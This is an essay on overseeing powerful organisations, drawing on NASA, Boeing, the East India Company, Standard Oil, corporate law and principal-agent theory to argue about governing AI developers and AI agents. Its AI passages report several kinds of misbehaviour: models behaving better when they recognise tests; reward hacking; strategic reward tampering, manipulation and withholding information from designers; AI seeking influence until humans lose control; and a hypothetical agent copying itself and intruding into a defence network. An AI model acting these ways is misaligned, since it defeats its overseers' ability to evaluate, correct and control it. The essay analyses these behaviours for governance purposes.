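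The investigators identified three root causes: NASA's hands-off approach early in the programme, Boeing's inadequate systems engineering, and a culture that accepted more risk in order to have two successful providers. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said in its announcement that the agency had let the goal of two providers influence engineering decisions, especially during and just after the mission. The schedule added to the pressure, with more than 30 launch attempts, according to Michigan Public's *NASA chief blasts Boeing, space agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026). For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date.

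NASA was sensible to want a second provider, and having one is how Wilmore and Williams got home. But the managers judging whether Starliner was safe belonged to a programme that needed it to succeed. Rejecting it would have left NASA dependent on SpaceX, which gave them a reason to approve it that had nothing to do with the condition of its thrusters. Isaacman still defends having two providers, so that pressure remains, and only someone who is not responsible for the number of providers could judge safety without it.

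Boeing also influenced what outsiders could learn. NASA cut material from the published report at Boeing's direction as well as where the law required it, most heavily in the sections on the technical causes. The public can therefore read more about the shouting than about why the thrusters failed.

### Boeing as its own inspector

Starliner's overseers knew too little about the spacecraft because NASA had limited its involvement. In certifying Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, the FAA went further and delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, who acted on the agency's behalf while Boeing managed and paid them. The plane's new MCAS software could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but some of the FAA officials assessing the plane did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October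 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

A congressional investigation found that Boeing employees working for the FAA had sometimes failed to pass on what they knew. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure. Congress tightened the FAA's control over these employees in 2020 but kept the system, because the agency has far too few engineers to do the work itself. Airliners have also had a very good safety record overall under delegation. Delegation seems to work best for familiar designs, where the regulator knows what to ask, but MCAS was new. Amodei's proposal to regulate frontier models as the FAA regulates aircraft would have to address this weakness, because almost everything about a frontier model is new and most of the experts work for the developers.

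### Safety teams and evaluators at AI companies

The company that wants to release an AI model also employs the internal safety team, sets its budget and can overrule it. This is the most important way in which such a team resembles Marshall's reliability office. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

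One resignation does not show that Robinson was right, since people leave companies for many reasons and outsiders can't see the decisions he objected to. But OpenAI's reply leaves the question of independence open, because the company still decides when slowing down is needed. NASA's managers also told the Columbia investigators that they believed they would stop a launch if they had to.

Developers also invite outside organisations to evaluate their models before release. This helps because outsiders have not spent years getting used to a fault. But the developer usually chooses the evaluators and decides how long they have and what they can see. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has some of the same reasons to soften criticism as a safety office funded by the programme it oversees. Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside the companies would improve their access, but their independence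 would still depend on who paid them and could dismiss them.

The essay *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, posted online in 2026, argues that AI developers are already normalising deviance. Its main example is Anthropic's disclosure, in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, that staff short of time had used the model to debug the software for evaluating it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own tests in this way and said it was monitoring the risk. According to the essay, this repeats the pattern seen with the O-rings, in which people record a known problem and then proceed.

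The comparison with the O-rings is partly right. An eroded O-ring was physical evidence that the booster was not working as designed, but nobody has shown that Opus 4.6 interfered with its tests. Anthropic accepted a weaker inspection, which is closer to the FAA's reliance on Boeing employees. Accepting weaker inspections would become normalisation of deviance if developers kept doing it because nothing had gone wrong yet. Anthropic treated a fault as a reason to stop when it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October.

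The essay proposes that a separate team, using a different model or no AI, verify any evaluation software that a model helped build. It also proposes giving outside evaluators at least 60 working days, rather than the 20 recommended in the European Union's code of practice, and giving an independent body the power to halt progress to the next level of capability. Sixty working days is about twelve weeks, longer than the gap between some releases, so no company is likely to adopt this minimum alone.

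The author attributes Apollo's success to independent checks and says that NASA skipped no steps, but NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon before it had tested the lunar module with a crew, partly because the module was late. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety offices had depended on the human spaceflight programme for money throughout the Apollo period. Apollo's engineers achieved a great deal without fully independent safety oversight, probably because they had ample money and their managers took safety seriously after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. Independent oversight matters most when funding and managers' concern for safety decline, as they did at NASA and may at an AI company in a close race.

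There is a strong case that NASA's experience applies directly to AI developers. People at NASA deferred to customers, took past success as proof of safety and made doubters prove their case, and none of these failures depended on the physics of rockets. The burden of proof may matter even more for AI, because there are no agreed tests for some of the worst risks, and whoever has to prove their case without such tests will usually lose.

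A developer could adopt the Columbia board's remedy now by appointing people with no responsibility for revenue or release dates to set its safety requirements and decide every exception, such as a release before testing is complete. The company's board would have to protect their budget. Regulators could require this without first agreeing on a numerical limit like the FAA's. Company leaders could still replace people they found inconvenient, so outsiders would need to know when that happened.

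### When the system recognises the test

NASA's managers misinterpreted the O-rings' behaviour, but that behaviour did not depend on who was watching. Some AI models, by contrast, can tell that they are probably in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Later that year, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to recognise tests and found that the model then misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that its good conduct in those tests had depended partly on recognising them.

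Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. The cars passed even though the regulators' laboratories were independent of the company. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Investigators could eventually find the deception in the software because people had written it there. But an AI model may learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, and no line of code would show that it had.

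Independence corrects for bias in the overseer, so by itself it does little about a system that changes its behaviour under observation. A model could mislead a scrupulous outside evaluator as easily as the developer's own staff. Outsiders do have one advantage, because they can devise tests the developer has never used in training. To check whether a model's conduct in tests is typical, they would also need the developer to give them records of how it behaves in ordinary use and access to its internal workings. Evaluators of a model that recognises tests therefore need more access than NASA's safety staff did.

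Applying NASA's lessons directly also means assuming that the overseers are people. Developers increasingly use AI models to write tests, read transcripts and flag bad behaviour, because there is far too much material for people to read. Separate budgets and reporting lines protect human inspectors from pressure, but they would not stop an AI inspector from sharing the faults of the model it inspects.

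## Incentives, liability and corporate law

Inspectors can act only on what they see. Company law relies more on rewards and penalties than on inspection, to give the people who run a company reasons to behave well when nobody is watching. This approach is appealing for AI systems that people cannot watch closely, and several legal scholars now want to extend it to them.

### How owners and courts steer a company

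Shareholders elect a company's directors, and the directors hire and dismiss its managers. Directors owe the company a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to enrich themselves at its expense, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. American courts rarely hold directors liable for an honest decision that turns out badly, but they are somewhat stricter with directors who make no attempt to monitor the company. After the two 737 MAX crashes, shareholders sued Boeing's directors, and in 2021 a Delaware judge let the case go ahead, partly because no board committee was specifically responsible for overseeing aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

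Listed companies also have to publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. Since 2002 American chief executives have had to certify those accounts personally, and can go to prison for up to 20 years if they wilfully certify false ones. But the company pays its auditor, much as an AI developer usually chooses its evaluators. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for advising it. Andersen approved Enron accounts that hid enormous debts.

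When a company breaks the law, a court can fine it or, in extreme cases, dissolve it. Fines fall on shareholders, who may have known nothing of the offense, so the law sometimes punishes managers too. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in one of its warehouses. He had the authority to correct the problem, though he had not caused it.

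These tools serve two purposes that can conflict. Directors' duties, audits and pay in company shares mostly protect owners from managers, while fines and prison protect everybody else from the company. A manager loyal only to the shareholders will break the law whenever that is profitable. Similarly, an AI model can harm other people by doing exactly what its user wants.

### What a principal can measure

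*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) explains why managers' interests diverge from owners'. Suppose a manager owns a whole company and considers spending $100,000 of its money on a grander office. The manager would bear the full cost, so the office is only worth buying if it is worth at least $100,000 to them. If the manager had first sold 90% of the shares, the same office would cost them only $10,000, and the other shareholders would pay the rest.

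Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of this conflict into three parts. Owners spend money on monitoring and motivating the manager, the manager spends money on reassuring them, and some loss remains because preventing it would cost more than the loss itself. Even a well-run company therefore tolerates some bad behaviour. That is sensible when the manager overspends on an office, but much harder to accept if the behaviour could cause a catastrophe.

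*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies principal-agent theory and the law on human agents to AI assistants that carry out tasks for people. *Multi-agent systems should be treated as principal-agent problems* (2026) extends the theory to AI models that delegate work to other models. The delegating model can't take in everything the others have read or see the parameters that shape their reasoning, so it has to rely partly on what they report.

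Paying for results can backfire, as Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Most jobs combine several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A strong reward for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores neglect their pupils' curiosity. If an important part of the job is hard to measure, a fixed salary may work better than a bonus.

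The American bank Wells Fargo pressed its branch staff to sell each customer as many products as possible, with a target of eight, and they opened up to 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank paid $185 million in penalties in 2016 and another $3 billion in 2020.

AI developers, like employers, can get the wrong behavior when they reward a measure that only partly captures what they want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle around targets that gave points and never finished the race. Employers can avoid this problem by paying a fixed salary, because people bring other motives to the job. Developers can rely less on other motives, because the rewards used in training help form the system's motives.

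### Contracts with gaps

Nobody can write a contract that states the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, though in theory such a contract would solve these problems for the principal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, list the reasons that economists and lawyers have found. People can't foresee every circumstance, describing them all would cost too much, and courts can't enforce a term that depends on facts nobody can verify. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

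A reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour in training, has gaps for much the same reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that flawed rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for them. Human contracts work because law and custom fill their gaps. For example, a seller knows that no judge would make the buyer pay for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that could fill the gaps in its instructions as people do.

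Language models have since learned much of this background from text, and any leading model could explain why the buyer need not pay. But a model that can identify what its designers would want may still not do it. Unlike a human employee, who arrives with separate interests, an AI system gets its goal from its designers and so should share their aims. When the reward differs from what they want, however, the system can sometimes score better by acting against them, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call weakly strategic behaviour. A strongly strategic system might also rewrite its own reward or manipulate people. If it expected its designers to revise the reward, it might withhold information to influence the revision. That would undermine any plan to leave gaps now and fill them later.

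### When a penalty deters

Law deals with deliberate wrongdoing by trying to make it unprofitable. In the standard account, which the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968, a penalty deters someone who cares only about money if:

probability of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose a firm could gain $10 million by breaking the law and has a one-in-three chance of being caught. To deter it, a fine would have to exceed $30 million. If the firm is worth only $20 million, even counting the gain, no court can collect that much. A fine that took everything would cost the firm $6.7 million on average, so it would still expect to gain $3.3 million by breaking the law. The state would have to raise the chance of detection above one half, or threaten the managers with a penalty that doesn't depend on the firm's wealth, such as prison.

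Limited liability adds to the problem. It means a company's owners can lose what they invested but do not owe its debts. This encourages people to invest in businesses they don't run, but it leaves victims to bear any harm that exceeds what the company can pay. For AI developers, the shortfall could be extreme. US regulators value a life at roughly $13 million, so a million deaths would come to about $13 trillion, more than any company is worth. An irretrievable failure might also leave no working court where victims could sue.

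The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI developers should pay for dangerous conduct before a catastrophe leaves them unable to pay. When an AI system caused a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Developers would also have to carry insurance. But a court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and there is no accepted method for doing so.

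### How often companies get away with it

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates that a corporate fraud has a one-in-three chance of being detected. Nobody can count undiscovered frauds directly, so the paper uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002, after the Enron scandal. All of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and those auditors, along with regulators and journalists, examined them unusually closely. If the clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, any extra fraud found among them would normally have stayed hidden.

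Frauds surfaced about three times as often among Andersen's former clients as elsewhere, which implies that about two in three normally go undetected. The true share could be higher, because some frauds must have gone undetected even under the extra scrutiny. It could also be lower if Andersen's clients were already more prone to fraud than average, although the economists found little sign of that. They estimated that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a margin of error from 7% to 14%.

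Penalties often fail to reform the companies that get caught. For *Corporate Crime* (1980), Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager examined 477 of the largest American manufacturers and found that federal agencies had brought at least one charge against 300 of them in 1975 and 1976. Thirty-eight companies accounted for 52% of all the violations, an average of 23.5 each. Large companies have more opportunities to break rules, and the study can't show how these companies would have behaved without penalties, but some of them evidently treated penalties as a running cost. In 2021 the US deputy attorney general said that between 10% and 20% of major corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before.

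Still, about nine in ten large companies do not commit securities fraud in a given year, even though most would get away with it. Some managers probably fear prison, or a fall in the share price that would cost far more than the fine. Others are unwilling to cheat. The data can't separate these reasons, and the difference matters for AI because legislators can create a penalty, but an unwillingness to cheat has to come from the agent.

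### Whether a smarter agent is a worse one

All of this evidence comes from agents about as clever as their principals. In 2019 Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems become ever better at hitting measurable targets, such as profits or the number of complaints to the police, while people get less of what they really want. Some systems would also seek influence for its own sake, until people could no longer take back control.

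The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that this does not fit what economists know about agents. An agent whose knowledge or actions are hidden can often extract more from the principal than the job would otherwise pay, a surplus that economists call agency rent. According to Hanson, research has found that this problem gets worse when results are noisy, when agents are hard to replace and when they can easily coordinate, but not that it gets worse when agents are smarter. Most models assume agents who reason perfectly, and still predict modest rents. He thought it far from obvious that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse with more capable advisers. In his view, it is up to people who expect disaster to show why AI is different.

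Stuart Armstrong argued in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it. The losses in economists' models are therefore modest only if institutions or rivals are strong enough to stop the agents, and he doubted that anyone could count on this with powerful AI. He also pointed out that advisers have deposed child monarchs. A commenter on his post objected that adult rulers lose their thrones too, so the gap in wisdom would seem to be to blame only if child rulers lost theirs more often.

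Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examine the question most thoroughly in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They searched the literature and asked specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They also found that the models' results depend heavily on their exact assumptions, so a finding about one kind of job may not hold for another.

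Their review suggests that perfect rationality means less in these models than it seems to. The economist lists everything the agent could do, such as working hard or slacking off, and the principal usually knows the whole list. A perfectly rational agent picks the best option on it. It can't think of an action the economist left out, and it can't corrupt the court, because economists assume in nearly all the models that courts enforce contracts. People who fear superintelligence worry mostly about actions that nobody anticipated. The models exclude such actions from the start, so they provide no evidence that these actions won't happen.

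Carlier and Davidson also put Hanson's criticism to Christiano, who said that his scenario needs only ordinary agency rents. AI systems would accumulate wealth and influence as other agents do, and the worst harm would come later, from how they used that wealth and influence. An employee who saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer may have earned only normal agency rents.

One commenter thought this was too easy on the critics. The commenter argued that real employers are often unaware of what their employees might do, and that if models that ignore this explained real companies badly, economists would have had good reason to build better ones. That is a fair defence of the models as accounts of ordinary firms. But employers, being human too, can imagine most of what their employees might try, and people may not be able to do that with a superintelligence.

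The existing research therefore doesn't predict disaster, but it gives little reason to rule it out. Hanson's list of what makes agents troublesome is more useful. Developers can replace one copy of a model with another, and customers can switch to a rival's model, which should limit the rents that models can extract. But copies may coordinate more easily than employees, and people will find the models' work harder to check as it becomes more advanced. For the most dangerous cases, Carlier and Davidson suggest studying military security instead, since guards have sometimes killed the rulers they were protecting.

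### Giving AI agents something to lose

Most AI liability proposals target the people who build or use a system. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want to deter the AI system as well. They begin with how hard it is to find out which system did what. They imagine someone asking an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the models involved no longer exist.

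Tracing an AI's harmful act to a human owner would help, but the owner may have had no practical way to prevent it. When a shop worker attacks somebody, the law can punish the worker as well as the employer, since the worker was in the best position to prevent the attack. Punishing an AI in the same way requires working out which copies share a goal. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to identical twins, one of whom always gets the blame for both. If the other twin doesn't care about her sister, punishment will never deter her. If they care equally about each other's success, one can accept the punishment and pass her assets to the other.

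The proposed "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a legal person that identifiable humans own and AI systems run. An AI manager would hold a digital key that works as the company's signature. It could give other AI systems limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100, and the law would treat everything done with those permissions as the company's own act. The owners would have limited liability, though a court could still pursue their personal assets if they had given the company too little capital or used it for fraud. A public registry would record each company's owners and keys. Eventually the law would require AI agents to act through an A-corp whenever they did anything economically significant, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials.

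Arbel and colleagues expect deterrence to follow because almost any goal takes resources, above all computing power. A manager whose company loses a lawsuit has fewer resources to pursue its goals, so it has a reason to obey the law even if it doesn't value the law for its own sake. It also has a reason to share its key only with systems that have the same goals. Companies whose managers choose badly will run out of money, and those that survive will tend to behave like single agents that the law can hold responsible. This kind of deterrence doesn't depend on an AI system being conscious or feeling fear.

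The scheme could fail to meet the deterrence condition. An AI agent loses little when a court seizes the company's assets next year if it only has to finish a job this afternoon, or if the human owner was going to take the money anyway. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might pay out everything as dividends, but suggest that an owner whose A-corp was doing well might let its AI managers spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. That would give them something to lose, but it would also fund goals that no human chose.

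Moreover, bankruptcy eliminates the companies that lose money, which are not the same companies as those that do harm. If A-corps hid fraud as well as ordinary companies do, they would go unpunished for two frauds in three, and competition would favour those that hid it best.

Another danger is that an A-corp would behave well only until it was rich enough to ignore the law. The paper replies that a lawful way to prosper makes rebellion less attractive, that courts can find and seize wealth held by an A-corp, and that other A-corps would want to defend a system they profit from. It does not claim that the scheme would solve alignment on its own. The reply is much more convincing for many AI agents with similar power than for a single superintelligence that the others could not stop.

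### The case against making AI a legal person

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, accepts that a state could make an AI system a legal person, as states have done with companies, temples and a river, but argues that none should at present. A company's decisions ultimately trace back to the people who make it up, whereas an AI system is a product whose actions may puzzle even its makers. Those makers could use its personhood to escape blame. If a self-driving car were a legal person, for example, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, even though the car owns nothing.

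Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, would rather strengthen existing law. Developers would have to keep their code traceable, oversee their systems strictly and show that they could pay for possible harm. Commerce doesn't need a new kind of legal person either, because the law already treats a contract made by software as the contract of whoever uses the software.

Unlike the car in this example, an A-corp has human owners and can hold assets. But Arbel and colleagues leave the amount of capital largely to the market and the courts, and pedestrians can't protect themselves by choosing to deal only with well-funded companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, the owner of a taxi that injured a man had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court held that this was not enough to make the owner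 pay personally. Any law creating A-corps would need Chesterman's requirement of financial security to avoid the same result. Chesterman allows that corporate structures for AI could be acceptable if any limits on liability were transparent and followed the ordinary rules. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether threatening the AI system adds anything to threatening its owners.

Some AI systems might become legal persons without anybody's approval. *Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018) describes a loophole that the legal scholar Shawn Bayern identified in American law. Someone sets up a limited liability company, writes into its operating agreement that an algorithm will make the decisions, and then withdraws as its only member. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work. If it did, the company would have no human in charge who could fear prison or disgrace. Drawing on the legal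 scholar Lynn LoPucki, Yampolskiy notes that forming a company can take as little as an hour and $70, so an algorithm could keep copies of itself in several countries, and a court that seized one copy's assets would not affect the rest.

He adds that such a company could create a subsidiary to carry out an illegal plan, take the blame and cease to exist, while a very rich one could pay its fines. Requiring every A-corp to have a human owner would close Bayern's loophole in countries that enforced the requirement, but it would not prevent throwaway subsidiaries, as the taxi owner's ten companies show.

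Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, doubts that penalties would control AI agents more capable than people. Developers and users may not want systems that could lose profitable opportunities if a court penalised them. People may be unable to disable a sufficiently capable agent. Its motives may also be so unlike those of people or companies that a penalty doesn't deter it.

Kolt finds a possible alternative in the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished people who obey a law to avoid punishment from people who accept it as a standard for their own conduct. An AI agent that accepted the law as a standard would obey even when nobody could catch it, and might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. Kolt considers this highly desirable but very hard to achieve or even measure, because AI systems tend to find shortcuts that pass a test without doing what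 the test was meant to check.

Most people in a company already have some respect for the law, so company law has never had to create it from nothing. A company run by AI would have only as much as developers had trained into its AI managers. Fines and seizures might therefore work less well on AI-run companies than on ordinary ones, unless alignment had already partly succeeded.

LeCun would reply that law already corrects corporations and governments, but Kolt describes its record with them as "to put it diplomatically, mixed". Courts still struggle to say what care a reasonable corporation should take, or whether a government can have a guilty mind. Legal recognition also helped companies become powerful enough to shape the law that governs them, and AI agents with broad legal rights could do the same. This has already begun in a small way, since several Claude models helped write the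 "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour.

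## Taking power back from an entity that influences its overseers

Penalties and duties leave a company with most of its powers. When they fail, a state can amend or revoke the charter that lets the company operate, break it into smaller companies, nationalise it or dissolve it, so that it is no longer a legal person.

These measures work only if the state is stronger than the company, since the company will usually resist. The state also needs time to act before the harm is permanent, and a substitute for whatever the company supplies. A break-up requires the least substitution, because the same staff can keep working in the same plants under new management. Nationalisation requires officials who can run the business, and dissolution requires someone else to do the work or a public willing to go without it.

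### A trading company with an army

On 31 December 1600, Elizabeth I granted a group of London merchants a charter and a monopoly of English trade with Asia. Their East India Company was mainly a trading business until 1757, when its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey. Eight years later the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company's army grew from 18,000 men in 1763 to 154,500 in 1805 (Robins, *The Corporation That Changed the World*, 2012). It peaked at 280,000, according to Cartwright's *The Armies of the East India Company*, and was larger than the British Army in the 1830s and 1840s.

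The rains failed in Bengal in 1769, and famine followed in 1770. The Company went on collecting taxes, while some of its staff bought up rice and sold it at famine prices. It spent 90,000 rupees on relief, about 0.5% of its annual revenue there. Estimates of the death toll range from 1.2 million to 10 million. In March 1771 the shareholders in London voted to raise their dividend to 12.5%.

The Company ran out of money the next year. Its costs in Bengal had outgrown its revenue, a banking crisis was spreading across Europe, and it owed the government nearly £1 million in unpaid taxes. In August 1772 the directors secretly told ministers that they needed at least £1 million more. Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million in 1773. In return, the Company had to recognise the British state's ultimate authority over its Indian territories, as UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*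 explains.

### What Parliament took away

Parliament took the Company's powers away in stages:

| Act | What the Company lost | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Sole control of its government in India, the privacy of its letters, and the votes of its smaller shareholders | Its trade monopoly and the right to elect its directors |
| 1784 | The final say on civil and military policy, and its shareholders' power to overrule the directors | Its monopoly, its dividend and most appointments |
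| 1813 | Its monopoly of trade with India | Its monopoly of trade with China, and the government of its territories |
| 1833 | All its commercial business | The government of its territories, and a guaranteed dividend of 10.5% |
| 1858 | Its territories, administration and army | The dividend |
| 1873 | Its existence, from June 1874 | Nothing, though its shareholders received £200 for every £100 of stock |

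The Crown did not take over until 1858, 85 years after the first of these Acts, partly because the government had come to rely on the Company's money. From 1767 the Company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year, and at one time customs duties on its imports supplied a tenth of the government's revenue, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. As early as 1693, the Company was caught bribing members of Parliament with its own shares, William Dalrymple writes in a passage quoted in Spontaneous Order's *Did Corporate Lobbying Nurture British Imperialism?* By the 1760s many members were shareholders, and men who had made fortunes in India were buying seats.

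The 1773 Act created the post of governor-general, first held by Warren Hastings, but gave the government no power to dismiss him. The directors voted to recall him in 1776, but the shareholders overruled them. Parliament voted to recall him in 1782, but the shareholders blocked that too, by 428 votes to 75.

In 1783 the government of Charles James Fox and Lord North tried to replace the East India Company's directors with seven commissioners appointed by Parliament. The bill passed the Commons easily. The Company campaigned against it, and George III, who hated Fox, let peers know he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy. The Lords rejected the bill and the government fell. But some of the opposition was principled. Jobs in India were so lucrative that many politicians feared whoever handed them out would control British politics. People who worry about a president taking over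 the leading AI developers have a similar fear.

William Pitt succeeded in 1784 largely because he left the East India Company's dividend and most of its appointments alone. That June, the Company's chairman warned Parliament that there would be financial trouble across Europe if the shareholders went unpaid, so Pitt let the Company borrow money to pay them.

Parliament made the most progress when the Company needed something from it. By then the Company's charter usually lasted 20 years, so it had to ask for renewal in 1793, 1813 and 1833. In 1812 it also asked for a loan of £2.5 million. In 1832 Parliament abolished many of the seats that the Company's supporters had been buying. The next election halved the Company's representation in the Commons, and a year later Parliament ended the Company's trade. The shareholders accepted this by 477 votes to 52, because Indian taxpayers would fund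 their guaranteed dividend for the next 40 years.

The people the Company ruled had no vote on any of this. Parliament condemned conquest in the 1784 Act, but the area under British control grew from about 7% of the subcontinent to 62% by 1856. British manufacturers had lobbied hard for the 1813 Act, and Parliament protected them with higher duties on Indian cloth while large amounts of their own cotton entered India. The population of Dhaka, a weaving city, fell from 150,000 to 20,000 by 1840. Forty-five of the Bengal army's 74 Indian regiments rebelled in 1857. The war and the famines it caused may have killed 800,000 Indians, according to a historian Cartwright quotes. The Crown took over only after the regiments rebelled. The final payment to shareholders added £12 million to India's debt.

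The Company never used its army against the British state, although for a time that army was larger than Britain's. Its directors and most of its shareholders lived within reach of British courts, and in 1784 bailiffs entered its London headquarters over an unpaid debt. Its officers were British, and the Royal Navy controlled the sea route to India. In 1858 the state could also replace the Company by taking over its administration and what remained of its army.

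### The break-up of Standard Oil

American courts dealt with Standard Oil much faster. At its height the company controlled about 90% of American oil refining. The federal government sued in November 1906 under a law against monopolies, and in May 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the company to break up within six months. It became 34 companies. The refineries and pipelines kept working, so customers did not lose their supply of oil.

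Even this took four and a half years, and it followed an earlier attempt. Ohio's supreme court had ordered the state's Standard Oil company to leave the wider group in 1892, but the owners reorganised and eventually put the business under a company in New Jersey, where the law was more favourable. The 1911 order worked better because a federal court's authority covered both states. The owners received shares in all the new companies, so the break-up did not make them poorer, and John D. Rockefeller became richer than before.

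### Elon Musk and the office that licenses SpaceX

A company can also weaken its overseer while leaving the overseer's formal powers intact. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, can happen without bribery because regulators often depend on the industry for information and hope to work there later. A firm with a lot at stake will lobby harder than millions of people who each have a little at stake, and it can also appeal to the politicians who appoint the regulator.

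In September 2024 the FAA proposed fining SpaceX $633,000 for alleged violations on two launches. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, threatened to sue and called for the head of the FAA, Mike Whitaker, to resign. Whitaker stepped down on the day of President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, nearly four years before his term was due to end. Musk then took charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut federal spending and regulation.

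That February, ProPublica reported that the FAA office that licenses launches had about 160 staff and a budget of $42 million a year, while launches had risen from 26 in 2019 to 157 in 2024. Moriba Jah, an aerospace engineer who had served on an advisory committee for the office, called Musk's position one of the most significant conflicts of interest he had seen in his career.

The White House responded by quoting Trump as saying of Musk that if a conflict arose, "we won't let him go near it". Trump's press secretary said Musk would excuse himself from contracts where necessary. The FAA, Musk and SpaceX did not answer ProPublica's questions. Sean Duffy, the new transportation secretary, had already promised a senator that he would review the penalties against SpaceX.

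After Starship exploded again in March 2025, neither Duffy nor the FAA tried to suspend or revoke its launch licence, Vogell and colleagues report. Musk left his government role at the end of May. In June, *Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) reported that his companies had faced at least $2.37 billion in potential liability from federal enforcement before Trump took office, and that many of the cases had since stalled or ended. Warren is a political opponent of Musk and Trump, and her office acknowledged that not every action on its list broke the law.

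The rules have also been moving in the direction SpaceX wanted. The FAA proposed simpler rules in July 2026, after Trump's order to speed up launch licensing (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing*).

This record shows that a regulated company's owner held power over his regulator, but it does not prove capture. Whitaker has not said why he left, and members of both parties had wanted faster licensing before Musk joined the government. The FAA still required SpaceX to investigate Starship's failures, and the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* announced a hiring push along with faster licensing. A government that only wanted to weaken the office probably wouldn't hire more people for it. But an honest decision to relax a rule is hard to tell from a captured one,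 so a conflict of interest does damage even if the official behaves well.

The government's dependence on SpaceX may matter more than Musk's months in office. When Musk and Trump quarrelled in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would start retiring Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the space station. He withdrew the threat within hours, but NASA had no American substitute ready.

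### AI companies' political spending in 2026

AI companies and their investors spent $79 million across 68 seats in the 2026 congressional elections, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. They spent it through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Most of the money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state rules. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*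 (Sledge, 2026).

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Sledge counts $21.3 million spent for and against him in the Democratic primary, and Stan's figures total about $23 million. Bores lost, although Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. The winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

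In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In November most Republicans backed by either side in close races lost, and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

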